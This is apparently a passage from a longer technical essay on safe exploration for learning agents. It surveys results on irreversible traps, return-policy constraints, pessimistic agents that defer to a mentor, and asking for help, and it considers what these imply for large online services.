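A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the learner can get. In Kosoy's example, one action earns 1 in every round, and the other leads to a state where every action earns 0 forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance. A rule that favours the first action fails in the world where the second is the good one, so any learner will lose, on average, about half of the possible reward in at least one of the two worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

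Adding a safe default does not solve this problem. Suppose a standard drug controls a patient's symptoms on half of all days. A new drug either controls them every day or does permanent damage with the first dose, after which neither drug works. Over 1,000 days, a learner that never tries the new drug avoids the damage but loses 500 good days if the drug works. A learner that tries it at once loses 500 good days if it is harmful. If the learner waits before trying it or decides by coin toss, the expected losses in the two cases still add up to 500 good days, so at least one of them is 250 or more.

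More data would not help, because the only informative observation is the one that may do the damage. Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 would allow the first dose on day 10, because it counts only the loss from one failed day, not from all the days after it. Any solution has to use information from outside the learner's own trials.

### Going only where there is a way back

A novice helicopter pilot hovers just above the ground, where cutting the engine does no harm. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalize this precaution as a constraint. If the learner is stopped at a random moment, it must have a policy for returning from there to its starting point that succeeds with probability at least p, averaged over the environments it considers possible.

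The learner must identify a return policy before it sets out. If the way back is on the left in half of the possible worlds and on the right in the other half, setting out is unsafe even though a way back exists in every world. A list of permitted actions would not be enough, because an action can be safe once and dangerous when repeated.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard in general, so large cases would probably take too long to solve. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition uses the average of the possible environments, minus a penalty wherever they differ, so it never overstates the probability of return.

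They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but not back up. Over 15,000 steps, the unconstrained rover reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy before getting stuck in a crater. With p = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with p = 0.70 it was 35,975. Some caution evidently helps a learner explore more where traps are common.

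The rover had height data from orbit and could measure slopes from a distance, so it could learn about a crater without driving into it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation, but it also needs a set of states known to be safe and a way to infer the safety of their neighbours.

A tutoring system has no comparable way to foresee how a hard exercise will affect a pupil. The method is better suited to services where the operator can make actions reversible, for example by refunding a charge or keeping copies of deleted files. The operator can't undo the disclosure of private information once a stranger has read it.

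The same distinction limits a less demanding form of help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot learner that detects irreversible states, tries to avoid them and asks for help when it enters one. This works when a person can undo the mistake, for example by picking up an object the robot has pushed off a table.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

A learner can also treat novelty itself as the danger. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that keeps a large collection of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as data come in. At each step, it proceeds as follows:

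1. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 99%.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It prefers the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It leaves the step to a mentor if even that figure is zero, or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could do much better.

The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Let E be some event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

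(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The constant c compares the true model with a doomsday version of it, which is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can separate the two while E has never happened, so their relative probability stays at c. If β is high enough, the doomsday version is always among the models the agent considers. Any policy that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

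The designers don't have to define E, or even think of it. Guardrail metrics don't have this advantage, as the GPT-4o episode showed. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The proof also assumes that the true model is in the collection, and the calculation is intractable unless the collection is very simple.

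The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter could not say how soon. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a rate for a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability q to a permanent −L, its expected reward is at most

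(1 − q) − q × L,

which falls to −1 when q reaches 2/(L + 1). At −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% suspicion of permanent disaster is enough.

If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L, which roughly quadruples the main terms of the bound on the agent's shortfall. The bound therefore loosens very quickly when the agent must be protected against harms that take longer to describe.

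Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor in only about T^(2/3) of T steps. To achieve this, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, around step one million, a mentor takes over after about every 100 of the agent's own steps and stays for 230, so mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. That share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

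The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve a result that is beyond every mentor's ability. This is a problem for an online learner, whose purpose is to find options that nobody has tried. Both designs still rely on the mentor to try new actions first.

### Asking before acting

For problems with a finite number of states and hypotheses, Kosoy gave an early answer to how often the learner must ask the mentor and what the mentor must know. The mentor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with a planning horizon of a million steps has regret of order 32,000 and asks about 32 questions. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they multiply both figures by at least 1,000, so the regret bound exceeds the largest possible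 loss.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, aim directly at the chance of a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. Let m(t) be the probability that round t passes without one, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T).

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Total regret must approach zero as T grows, because average regret can be low even if an irreversible catastrophe occurs. The share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help must also approach zero.

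A proof shows that, in general, no learner can keep both its worst-case regret and the share of rounds in which it asks its mentor for help close to zero. As that share approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

The proof places all situations on a line and cuts it into sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the learner with the other sections. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Even at the highest risk the proof allows, each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

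Both quantities can approach zero if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is known to the learner and has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. New situations must also not concentrate too heavily in tiny regions. If an adversary can pick the situations freely, the class instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

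The learner also needs local generalization, Plaut and colleagues' term for the assumption that using the mentor's answer from one situation in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action from past answers. It acts on the prediction if the mentor has given that same answer in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks. Acting on a wrong prediction does little damage, because the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. The algorithm also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

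The 2025 sequel extends this to learners that pursue ordinary rewards in environments with traps. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and may end up somewhere better, so a learner that falls into a trap accumulates regret in every later round. If the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe is at most r for every risk function that fits the assumptions, its regret over T rounds is at most r × (T + 1). Regret per round therefore approaches zero whenever r does.

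For situations described by n numerical features, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. The resulting share of rounds with a question depends heavily on n:

| Features | Share of rounds with a question after a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
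| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

Plaut and colleagues say in the sequel that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing records could considerably reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The mentor only has to show what they would do in the present situation. The choice need not be the best one, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise every action that would lead to disaster. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor's behaviour, so a learner with a careless mentor may act just as unsafely.

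### Who answers for a million users?

The examples in these papers are a doctor overseeing AI surgeons and a driver ready to take the wheel, with one supervisor close to one machine. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests in a day. Even with only two features, the bound for that many requests is about 15 million questions. Answering them at a minute each would occupy about 31,000 people for an eight-hour shift.

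A large service would therefore need a program as its mentor, and the obvious candidate is the baseline policy, which answers at once and costs almost nothing to run. The learner could still improve on it to some extent. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favour the better one. But if the baseline always does the same thing, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will not try anything else. The learner may also do any permanent harm that the baseline does.

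Human help also has to arrive before the learner acts. A doctor may have an hour to review a dose, but a code suggestion is useless after a few seconds. While it waits, the learner needs something harmless to do, which is a version of the known safe action that stage-wise limits require. Tab can show no suggestion, but an app for people in a mental health crisis may have no harmless option, because not responding can also hurt them.

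*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) uses no mentor and relies entirely on the option to abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut show that with unbounded losses, one careless trial can make expected regret infinite. Conservative bandits avoid this only because their guarantees assume bounded losses.

Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Their learner abstains when a situation is beyond a certain distance from the familiar, or where its results already show that acting does harm. Regret per user approaches zero as long as the mix of situations stays fixed. They prove that no learner can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar.

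The trusted distance is ln T, where T is the expected number of users, so it is 6.9 for a service that expects 1,000 users and 13.8 for one that expects a million. Possible harm grows roughly in proportion to this distance, so the larger service may risk about twice as much harm to any one user. This makes sense for the operator's total, in which a single loss matters less as the number of users grows, but that doesn't justify the added risk to the person harmed. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T, since enough later users can offset any loss.

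Most of the theory has this problem when applied to services. If each user counts as a new episode, the process restarts after every disaster. A regret of √T over T users would allow 100 people out of 10,000 to lose everything, or 1,000 out of a million. The average loss falls from 1% to 0.1%, but ten times as many people are ruined. Kosoy objects that, under such results, many fatal mistakes count as acceptable.

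Pessimism can also stop protecting users from a harm once that harm has occurred. Suppose the mentor's choice permanently injures one user and the service keeps earning reward. The doomsday model predicted zero reward forever after such an injury, so the continued reward refutes it, and the agent loses its reason for avoiding that injury. The designers could count a second injury as a new event, but the protection weakens as the injuries recur. In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, ruling out the thousandth occurrence takes an L about 100,000 times larger than ruling out the first.

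The product in *Avoiding Catastrophe* fits the user's point of view much better. If m(t) is the chance that user t escapes permanent harm, the product is the chance that everybody does. This standard is demanding. If a million users each face a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that nobody is harmed is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version for sums. It counts permanently harmed users, so satisfying other users cannot offset a harm, and the expected number beyond those the mentor would have harmed approaches zero as T grows.

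That result still depends on the learner observing what the mentor observes. In the clinic described earlier, whose records left out frailty, a learner could take a doctor's answer for a robust patient and apply it to a frail one whose file looks the same. The learner would not ask the doctor about the frail patient, because the distance between the two files would be zero.
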